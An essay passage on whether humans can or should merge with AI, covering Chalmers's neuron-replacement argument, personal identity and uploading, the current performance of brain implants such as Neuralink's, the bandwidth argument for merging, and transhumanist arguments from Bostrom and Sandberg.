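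This reply shows that Clark and Chalmers didn't make a simple logical mistake, but it doesn't prove that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. They admit that they are partly recommending a more useful way to apply the word "belief". People who prefer the narrower use can still agree with them about everything Otto can do.

Neither side thinks that being inside the skull matters in itself. Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could in principle extend outside the brain, though they think it doesn't. Their argument also implies that connecting a chip to a brain doesn't make the chip think if it wasn't thinking when it sat on a desk. Moving a chatbot from someone's phone to an implant would make it quicker to use, but the person would still be consulting it rather than merging with it.

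### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Otto's notebook leaves his brain unchanged, but replacing brain tissue raises a harder question because the person might end up with no living brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines doing this gradually. Surgeons replace one neuron with a silicon chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and responds to them as the neuron did. They then replace a neighbouring neuron, link the two chips directly, and continue until only chips are left. At one neuron per second, replacing all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years (own calculation), so any real procedure would have to replace huge numbers of them at once.

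The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the person behaves the same throughout. If the final system isn't conscious because silicon is the wrong material, then consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade away gradually. Chalmers considers a sudden disappearance very implausible, because replacing a single neuron would then end all of the person's experience.

The remaining possibility is that consciousness gradually fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, although he hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that consciousness wouldn't fade, and that the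 final silicon system would be as conscious as the original person.

The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might notice the loss but be unable to report it, wanting to cry out "I'm going blind" but hearing their own voice calmly say "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done anyway and the chips only imitate the missing ones.

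Chalmers has a related argument about the character of experience. Suppose silicon would make a red apple look blue, and surgeons install a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. Each flick of the switch would change the apple's apparent colour, yet the patient would notice nothing. Chalmers thinks this is absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change, because the rest of the brain gets exactly the same signals from either circuit.

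Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports a similar objection by Ned Block to the case of Joe. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because it works just like the original. But if Joe's experience has faded and he can't tell by introspection, then something is wrong with his introspection. Calling him healthy because his chips send the right signals assumes that only the signals matter.

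Mogensen also explains how the material could matter without consciousness either fading or suddenly disappearing. Water is H₂O, and a different liquid that looked and tasted the same wouldn't be water. Consciousness might likewise be a particular pattern of activity in brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as *brain* activity, just as there is no exact point at which a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. Halfway through, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe was conscious, which is different from his having dull experiences that he mistook for bright ones.

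This proposal has its own drawback, since it implies that there may be no fact about whether a man cheering at a basketball game is experiencing anything. It also assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that a conscious experience is a pattern across much of the brain. Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial. Chalmers's argument still makes it harder to insist that consciousness requires living tissue, but it doesn't settle the question.

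Surgery also wouldn't show whether replacing brain circuits with silicon changes a patient's experience. Chalmers accepts that the patient would report that everything felt the same, and that this wouldn't be proof. The chips would produce that report whether or not the experience had changed.

The argument also applies only to exact functional duplicates, so it fails if chips can't do everything neurons do. People who want to merge with AI usually want to think better, which means installing something that behaves differently from the tissue it replaces. That wouldn't necessarily reduce their consciousness, but they couldn't use this argument to rule out a reduction.

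### Whether the same person survives

Suppose the silicon system is fully conscious. It might still be a different person who has the original's memories.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), analyses survival in terms of psychological continuity. Memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character link you to the person you were yesterday. Parfit calls the connection strong if it includes at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An eighty-year-old who remembers nothing from the age of five can still be continuous with that child, because each day in between connects strongly to the next. Parfit thought the links could matter just as much if a machine maintained them, so a conscious emulation with your memories and character could give you nearly everything worth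 having in survival.

Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism, and that psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for our survival. On this view, a person in a permanent vegetative state still exists, because the animal is still alive. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body, you would stay behind without it, and somebody else would wake up with your memories. Many people find this hard to believe, but if Olson is right, nobody can survive by being uploaded, because an animal can't become software.

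The difficulty with uploading is easier to see if the original survives. Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain harmlessly at noon and starts an emulation a minute later. The woman and the emulation both remember Anna's childhood and expect to go home to her family. They can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person, yet one might have a headache while the other doesn't. The woman has the better claim to be Anna. If the staff offered to kill her painlessly because she was now safe in the computer, she would probably refuse.

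Now suppose the scan destroys Anna's brain. The clinic runs the same emulation as before, and the only difference is that the woman in the chair is dead. It is hard to see how her death could turn a copy into Anna.

Parfit accepted that a copy isn't the same person if the original is still alive. In his version, a machine sends a replica of him to Mars but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live on Earth. He argued that having the replica live on is about as good as ordinary survival, because we should care about psychological continuity, not identity. The argument is consistent, but people who hope to upload themselves usually want to be there afterwards. Parfit offers them only someone who continues their mental life, and argues that they shouldn't want more.

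Gradual replacement looks safer because there is only one candidate for being the original person at each moment. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain every month for 100 months and suggests that the person survives. If so, we could shorten the intervals to days, minutes and finally seconds, and ask at what speed the person would no longer survive. This is a challenge for anyone who accepts gradual replacement but thinks that a fast, destructive upload is death.

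Even gradual replacement doesn't guarantee that the result is the original person. If the surgeons kept all the tissue they removed and reassembled it into a working brain, there would again be two candidates for the original person. The reassembled brain would contain all the original matter, while the silicon one would have the unbroken history.

Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), warns that enhancement can raise the same problem as uploading. People might buy an enhancement to improve their lives but end those lives instead, leaving someone cleverer in their place. Many enthusiasts for merger think that a person is a pattern of information. An enhancement changes that pattern, so they need to explain how much change a person can survive. Because philosophers haven't settled what survival requires, Schneider advises caution about radical enhancement.

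A person can survive a large change, since adults differ enormously from the children they were. By Parfit's standard, the speed of a change matters more than its size. Someone who gained a better memory, then faster reasoning, then a calmer temperament over twenty years could keep a strong connection from each day to the next. An implant that replaced most of a person's memories and values in one afternoon would break that connection, even if the body remained perfectly healthy.

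### Which mergers put survival at risk

The risk depends mainly on what happens to the existing brain and mind, not on how intelligent the machine is.

| Kind of merger | If survival is psychological continuity | If a person is a human animal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tools and wearable aids | The person survives | The person survives |
| Implants beside living tissue | The person survives unless the implant rapidly rewrites memory and character | The person survives |
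| Gradual replacement of the brain | The person survives if the mind carries over at each step | The person survives at first, but it is unclear what happens once machinery controls breathing and other basic functions |
| Emulation that destroys the brain | Continuity holds if the emulation is conscious | The person dies |
| Emulation that leaves the original alive | The original survives, and the copy is equally continuous with the earlier person | The original survives, and the copy is someone else |

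On either view, then, a person survives ordinary use of phones, chatbots and today's medical implants. Clark and Chalmers do think that Otto himself extends into his notebook, so burning it might harm him much as a brain injury would. But he would survive, as people survive brain injuries.

Destructive emulation is the clearest danger, since a person who chose it would be risking their life on Parfit's view being right and on the emulation being conscious. Asking earlier emulations whether the procedure had worked would not reduce the risk. Each would remember entering the clinic and would sincerely say yes, but it would say the same if the original person were still alive.

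## Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI

Even a merger that people survive could leave them far behind AI. Most companies that talk about merging are working on brain-computer interfaces, and so far they have tested these mainly on people with paralysis.

### What implants do now

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. A robot sews more than 100 thin threads into the part of the brain that plans movement. Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds* reports that the threads carry over 1,000 electrodes in total. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in this part of the brain still fire, and software turns their activity into cursor movements. More than 30 people had received the implant by November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips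 in Human Brain*.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second conveys 10 bits per second. *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one Neuralink participant has reached 11.32 bits per second. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Nobody outside Neuralink has checked the record, and laboratories use different tests, so comparisons with other devices are rough.

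Other systems let people type by trying to move their fingers, or talk by trying to speak. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude and colleagues describe a typing system that two people have used. Most of the speech results come from a comparison in 老孙去也's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026).

| System | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
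| Typing, BrainGate researchers (2026) | 22 | 1.6% |
| Speech, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Speech, University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | About 25% |
| Speech, Neuralink (2026) | 75 | 5.8% |

One participant's typing speed is close to the 27 words per minute at which able-bodied people of the same age send texts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. The other participant typed less than half as fast. Neuralink's speech result comes mainly from one person's first week, and the company has not published a full paper. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, about the speed of conversation.

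The strongest evidence of everyday usefulness comes from the University of California, Davis. A man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. His family can start the system without a researcher present. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he also works full time.

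Other companies are at earlier stages or have simpler devices. Paradromics implanted its device in its first long-term participant in June, and by September she could answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone (Paradromics, 2026). Synchron threads a 16-electrode mesh through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but picks up much less detail. Ten people had received the implant by late 2025. Neuracle has China's only approved implanted interface, according to 钱 (2026). The device rests on the membrane around the brain and helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove.

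No brain-computer interface has been shown to raise a healthy person's mental ability above normal. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own healthy brain. Kennedy temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation and gained no new skill. The most promising evidence for enhancement is probably a 2018 study in which Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and improved recall by about 35%. But their patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the study doesn't show that a normal memory would improve. Neuralink's cursor record might count as superhuman, but it only measures skill at pointing.

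### Interfaces without electrodes in the brain

Few healthy people would have brain surgery to move a cursor faster, so several companies are looking for less invasive methods. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026. It proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain. It has not shown that this works in people.

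Kurzweil joined a smaller company, Subsense, as an adviser in September. Subsense wants people to inhale magnetic nanoparticles that travel to the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and showed only a non-working model of the cap.

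Gentler methods could also reach more of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph sells ultrasound as the alternative, but its limit is higher than electrodes usually reach. Each electrode would have to record about 860 neurons (own calculation), and it usually picks up a handful. Aleph's ultrasound tracks blood flow, which rises a second or more after neurons fire. That may be fast enough to see what someone is looking at, but it is slow for a conversation.

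### How far brain emulation has got

In 2024 an international group of researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, covering about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple computer model in which every neuron follows the same basic rule. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and starting to eat. That result is impressive for such a simple model, but the model doesn't learn and has none of the mapped fly's memories.

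The largest comparable map of a mammal's brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and takes up 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain is about 1.2 million times the size of that sample, so mapping one in the same way would produce nearly two million petabytes (own calculation). A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes with experience. Scientists have had a wiring map of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour in a computer.

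### The argument that merging keeps people relevant

In a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. Musk has argued since the same year that people need a faster connection to computers to stay useful alongside AI. Kurzweil described smartphones at the Subsense event as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. A version of the argument that draws on all three runs:

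1. AI will surpass unaided people at most intellectual work.
2. People who fall far behind AI will lose their say over what happens.
3. The slow connection between brains and computers is the main thing holding people back.
4. A person with a fast connection to an AI will achieve more than the AI could alone.
5. Healthy people will get that connection before AI leaves them far behind.
6. So merging will keep people relevant.

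AI has already surpassed people in parts of mathematics and programming. It may take much longer in fields where testing ideas is slow, but the first premise looks likely over a few decades.

The second is less certain, because people can have power without being the most intelligent. Shareholders employ managers who understand the business better than they do, and voters dismiss governments full of experts. But both rely on courts and police to enforce their rights. If AI systems ran those institutions, or could reliably outwit them, legal rights might not protect anyone.

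### Ten bits per second

Musk's case rests mainly on bandwidth, or how fast information can pass between a person and a computer. A computer can send billions of bits per second, far more than a person can type.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated how fast people produce information. A very good typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's output at about 10 bits per second. They got similar figures for other activities, including video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

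They conclude that a brain implant would not help much, because Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already carry. By the same method, Neuralink's 75 words per minute is about 6 bits per second, and its target of 140 words per minute is about 12 (own calculation). Such speeds would greatly help someone who can't speak, but people who can speak can already reach them with a microphone.

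Devices can carry more than this. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits per second in sheep, from a test in which researchers played sounds to the animals and identified the sounds from brain activity. The result shows how much the implant can record, not how quickly a sheep or a person can decide what to communicate. Paradromics warns that the result doesn't carry over directly to other uses.

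The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep someone upright. Their criticism is fair for the brain as a whole. But someone who wants to keep up with AI at physics or business needs faster deliberate thought, and the estimate describes deliberate thought much better than it describes bodily control.

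Suppose an implant did double a person's output. Priya, an engineer, designs one pump a week without the implant and two with it. Her company also runs 1,000 copies of an AI, each of which designs ten equally good pumps a week, for a total of 10,000. The implant raises Priya's share of the designs from about 0.01% to 0.02%.

Her gain also happens only once. Training efficiency has been doubling about every 4.5 months. If better software doubles the number of copies the company can run at the same rate, her share will fall back to 0.01% within five months. To keep up for five years, she would need to become about ten thousand times as productive (own calculation).

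The implant matters much more if the company can't sell a design until Priya has checked it. If each check takes an hour, she can approve 40 designs a week, and an implant that halves the time doubles the company's output to 80. But a competitor that skips the checks could sell 10,000. So Priya would stay relevant because of the rule that someone must check the designs, and the implant would only reduce how much that rule limits the company's output.

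### Whether the brain or the link is the limit

Bostrom made a similar objection in *Superintelligence* before Neuralink existed. He argued that the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second, and that a faster connection wouldn't help the brain work out what the data mean any sooner. He also doubted that brains could exchange thoughts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas computers can share a standard file format.

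Defenders of merging can answer that words and keyboards are slow ways to convey thought. An architect may picture a building in a moment and then spend an hour describing it. An implant that read the picture directly would save that hour, even if the architect thought no faster.

Aleph describes research in which a computer used brain scans to reconstruct what people were looking at. But a camera could have recorded the same scene more accurately. Reconstructing imagined pictures would be more useful, but it is harder. The architect's mental picture may also be much vaguer than it seems, in which case the architect spends much of the hour deciding where the stairs and windows should be.

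Software is also getting better at handling differences between brains and changes in their signals. Precision Neuroscience has combined recordings from 70 patients into one map, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), and argues that a whole-brain interface depends more on data than on hardware. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, after which some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. So Bostrom may have been too pessimistic about reading signals. But these results mostly concern movement and perception, which occupy similar places in everyone's brain, and nobody has found a comparable layout for opinions on subjects such as tax policy.

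Kurzweil goes further and expects artificial neurons in the cloud to extend the cortex, the brain's outer layer. People would then do some of their thinking there instead of sending questions to a computer and reading the replies. Musk similarly describes AI as a third layer on top of the cortex and the older parts of the brain. The extra thinking would happen outside the brain, so the brain's speed would not limit it.

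But it makes the person's contribution harder to identify. If the artificial part does 99.9% of the thinking, it could presumably do nearly as well without the brain. The person might still value taking part, as the previous section's discussion of extended minds suggests. To keep people relevant, though, the brain has to add something the machine lacks.

### What people add to AI

Many experiments have tested whether people and AI work better together, although none used implants. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

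Adding the AI usually helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified bird species correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together only 69%. The people in the second experiment weren't good enough to tell when the AI was wrong, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

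Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for creative tasks such as writing, but only about a tenth of their data came from those tasks. The AI systems they studied are also far weaker than today's.

In a newer test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to decide what might be wrong in medical scenarios and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the AI's replies. With a faster connection to the AI, they still would not have known which symptoms mattered. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details,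 though this would be an improvement in the AI.

Workplace studies often look more encouraging. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that one person with AI developed product ideas as good as those of two people without it. But they didn't test AI by itself, so we can't tell from the study how much the person added. Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann proof is a clearer case of a person adding something.

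People will probably keep their advantage in knowing what they want for longer than their other advantages. An AI might design a better city than any planner, but the residents still have to say whether they prefer quiet streets or late-night bars. Stating a preference takes little bandwidth. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose one of more than a thousand options every second, far faster than anyone can think about them. So people might keep their say through instructions and votes, and a brain implant would add little to either.

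### Which would come first

Implant surgery is quick. The first British patient to receive a Neuralink implant moved a cursor and went home the next day, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Showing that a device is safe and useful takes up most of the time.

Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant, in January 2024. In November 2026 American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a large study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial will follow people with severe paralysis from ALS for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If recruitment takes a year, the last follow-up would end around the start of 2030 (own calculation), though regulators might accept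 earlier results. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists Neuralink's smaller speech study as due to finish in October 2028, and it must report results by October 2029.

None of these trials involves healthy people. A paralysed person may accept a risk of infection or bleeding to be able to speak, but the same risk is much harder to justify for someone who can already talk. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary enhancement only after the technology has matured and proved consistently safe in patients. That probably means the mid-2030s at the earliest, and only if such an implant improves thinking at all.

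Durability could add to the delay. Only 10% to 15% of the electrodes in Neuralink's first patient were still working by the summer of 2024, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Paradromics (2026) has recorded stable signals for more than four years, but in two sheep rather than in people. A healthy thirty-year-old would want an implant that lasts for decades or is at least easy to replace.

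Musk's forecasts have been much too fast. Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* notes that in 2024 he called more than 1,000 implants achievable in 2026. The actual number is a little over 30. He also expected implants to beat the speed record "by orders of magnitude" within years, but Neuralink's best cursor speed has risen only about 40%, from about 8 bits per second in 2024 to 11.32. Over the same period, AI has gone from completing tasks that take people minutes to completing tasks that take them a day or more.

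Genetic enhancement would take even longer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's expected IQ by up to about 11 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that the genetic predictors then available would allow a gain of only about 2.5 points. A child from an embryo chosen today would start university around 2045, with an advantage that many of today's students already have by chance. Selecting over several generations could achieve more, but each generation would take decades unless scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryos' cells.

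If AI keeps improving at anything like its current pace, it will be far ahead of humans before healthy people can buy a useful implant. Humans could merge with AI first only if AI progress slowed sharply or governments held it back for decades.

### If superintelligence delivers the technology

Defenders of merging can fairly reply that these timetables are based on people doing the research, and that a superintelligent AI could do it much faster. This is speculative, but it would be strange to expect an AI to transform physics and chemistry but make no difference to brain implants.

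AI already helps decode brain signals and trace neurons in microscope images. A superintelligent system might design electrodes that don't irritate tissue, or find a way to read neurons without surgery. It could run many trials at once and spot side effects earlier. But testing an implant in 10,000 people for a month can't show what happens after ten years. To predict that reliably without waiting, the AI would need a very accurate model of the living brain, which might take years of experiments to build. Even so, AI might shorten the work from the fifty years people would need to about five.

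Emulation might gain the most, because it depends heavily on collecting and interpreting data. An emulation could also run faster than a brain and in many copies, which would avoid several of the limits on implants. But an emulated person would still think like a person, and would have to compete with AI systems that engineers had designed for the work. To keep up, the emulation might have to alter its mind so much that it would again be unclear whether the original person had survived.

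In this scenario people merge with AI only after the explosion, so merging can't help them get through it. Musk and Altman hoped merging would stop AI from leaving people behind, but here it already has, and people depend on the AI, or on whoever controls it, to help them catch up. People without implants would first have to make the AI safe and decide who controls it. They could then take their time over whether to merge, but they might never get that choice if they failed.

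## The transhumanist case for merging

People may want to merge with machines to live longer or improve their memory, even if merging can't help them keep up with AI. Transhumanists have made this case most fully. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form".

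In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More describes the aim of transhumanism as improvement without an end point, and rejects the common idea that transhumanists want to make people perfect. He says transhumanism doesn't depend on any particular forecast or technology, so a transhumanist can doubt Kurzweil's dates, or doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. A pill that improved memory would serve the purpose as well as a brain implant. Most transhumanist arguments are therefore about enhancement in general, and merging with a machine is only one way to achieve it.

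### Three different claims

Transhumanists make three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. People should be free to enhance themselves.
2. Enhancement would be good for them.
3. Humanity ought to pursue enhancement.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) makes the first claim, favouring "wide personal choice" about memory aids, life extension and other modifications. Bostrom (2008) defends the second in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, arguing that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. He calls a being posthuman if its healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. The artist and designer Natasha Vita-More comes closest to the third in *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983, last revised in 2020), which calls augmentation of the body and brain "essential to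 prevail".

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, many people think splitting your tongue to look like a lizard's is a mistake, but wouldn't ban it. The third claim can conflict with the first. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg points out that if humanity had a duty to become posthuman, anyone who preferred to stay as they are would be failing in that duty.

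Bostrom sets aside whether enhancement is feasible, what it would cost, how risky it would be and what it would do to society. So even if he is right that a posthuman life would be good, it might still be wrong to try to create one.

### The argument from continuity

Transhumanists often argue that enhancement is nothing new:

1. Glasses, vaccines and writing all improve on what the body and mind can do unaided.
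2. Nearly everyone accepts them.
3. Future enhancements don't differ from them in any way that matters morally.
4. So people should accept safe future enhancements too.

Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species. Of the three examples, glasses support the argument least, because they usually restore normal sight and so aren't enhancements in the strict sense. A measles vaccine is a better example because it gives a healthy child resistance they would otherwise lack. Writing is the best example because it lets people store far more information than anyone could memorise.

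The philosopher Nicholas Agar challenges the third premise in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what is now humanly possible. He argues that many experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are, and that radically enhanced people could lose them. For example, a mother with a slightly better memory would still enjoy playing chess with her son. If she thought a thousand times as fast as he did, each ten-second pause would feel to her like nearly three hours.

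Bostrom replies that children change radically when they grow up. They lose interest in their toys and gain abilities they couldn't have imagined, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. He adds that people who learn to appreciate difficult music can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans could live among others like themselves.

The comparison with children is helpful but incomplete, because adults can tell us what adult life is like, while nobody has lived a posthuman life. Agar can't say exactly where moderate enhancement ends, but two extremes can be really different without a sharp line between them.

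Allen Porter suggests that transhumanists stress continuity partly to reassure people who fear a break between humans and posthumans. That wouldn't make the argument from continuity wrong, but it is in tension with Bostrom's definition of a posthuman, which is outside the range of anything people are used to. The argument is therefore much stronger for an implant that modestly improves memory than for the merger Kurzweil expects.

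### The argument from welfare

Bostrom's main argument is about what makes a life go well:

1. People value good health, clear thinking and the capacity to enjoy life.
2. People who already have a lot of these usually still want more.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if more of them stopped being valuable just above the present human maximum.
4. So posthuman levels would probably be good for most people, if they remained themselves.

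His evidence is strongest for health. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If frail people value extra life that much, healthy people of the same age would probably value it more.

Surveys of younger people are harder to interpret. Asked how long they would like to live, only 27% of respondents in one survey said to 100 or beyond. Later in the same survey, 64% said living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom concludes that we shouldn't take people's first answers too seriously.

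For intellectual abilities, he relies on his own impression that gifted people are at least as keen to improve as everyone else. Part of the reason may be that talent brings money and fame. To exclude those motives, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books and musical instruments, and guesses that the best musicians would still practise the most. His guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

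Bostrom also expects new kinds of experience. Young children can't understand why adults care about romantic love, and we may be in the same position with posthuman emotions. He also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and hears from a traveller about a vast landscape beyond it. He thinks the tribe should expect to find great riches there. But the landscape probably also contains deserts and predators, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible. The comparison gives a good reason to explore, provided that the explorers can come back.

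In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a problem for anyone considering a change they can't reverse. She imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but they also say you can't understand what it's like until you try. You would have to choose without knowing what the new life is like, and the change may alter what you want. Your friends' enthusiasm might show that being a vampire is good, or only that becoming one makes people like it.

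This weakens Bostrom's second premise for radical changes. He treats people who have more of a capacity as the best judges of its value, but an implant that changed people's values would also change their judgment. Most people seem wary of such changes. Sandberg cites a survey in which 35% to 54% of students would enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness.

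Defenders of enhancement can reply that becoming a parent raises the same problem, as Paul argues, and that this doesn't make having a child irrational. Paul suggests we can choose such an experience because we want to discover what it is like. Bostrom's answer is to change gradually. He thinks people are most likely to remain themselves if they choose each step freely, add abilities without losing old ones, and keep their memories and many of their relationships.

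A gradual process would let people stop if they disliked the results, as long as each step left them able to judge it. Someone could try a memory implant for a month and then switch it off, but they couldn't undo an upload that destroys the brain. Many of the benefits on Bostrom's list are also easy to understand. A seventy-year-old can see the value of healthy knees without imagining a new form of consciousness.

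### The right to change your own body

The third argument doesn't depend on enhancement being good for anyone. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defends "morphological freedom", the right to modify your own body or leave it alone. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from more familiar rights:

1. People have a right to live and to seek happiness.
2. They can't do either unless they are free to act and have control of their own bodies.
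3. Some people need to change their bodies or brains to pursue happiness as they see it.
4. So people have a right to make such changes.

This is a negative right, so other people must not interfere but don't have to help. For example, if Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it.

The right also protects people who refuse to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including some who have made their disability part of who they are and don't want a cure. Sandberg thinks a right both to change and not to change would protect those who don't want a cure better than a ban on forced treatment, because people who want to change would also have a reason to defend that right.

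The right to refuse an implant protects people much less well from competition than from force. Suppose an implant lets translators work twice as fast. Nobody forces Marta, a translator, to get one, but within a few years agencies pay so little per page that only translators with implants can make a living. She still has the right to refuse, but she would lose her job if she did.

Dale Carrico, a critic whom Sandberg discusses, argues that real consent requires reliable information, universal healthcare and a guaranteed income. Sandberg sees this mainly as a disagreement between liberals and social democrats about how to share resources. He may be right, but a transhumanist who wants Marta to have a real choice must still support something like Carrico's conditions as well as the negative right.

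Sandberg accepts that duties to other people limit a person's right over their own body. Turning your skin green hardly affects anyone else, but a person who became a hundred times as capable as everyone around them could dominate the rest. The argument from bodily rights is a good case for letting adults take risks with their own bodies, but it doesn't establish that society must accept every change to the balance of power that might follow.

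### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a very reliable supply and the other with a much less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60% chose the combination they already had, and only about 6% chose the other group's.

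Their test for this bias runs as follows:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a human capacity would have bad consequences overall.
2. The same person thinks that reducing it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. A capacity can have many possible levels, and few of them can be better than the levels just above and below.
4. So the person needs to explain why the present level happens to be one of those few. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

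Adam Kolber applied the test to memory in 2006, according to EA Forum's *Reversal test*. Suppose a safe treatment would let people remember 10% more of what they learn, and Ruth thinks it would do more harm than good. If she would like people to remember 10% less, her view is consistent, but she should welcome a treatment that weakens memory. Otherwise, she has to explain what is so good about the present level.

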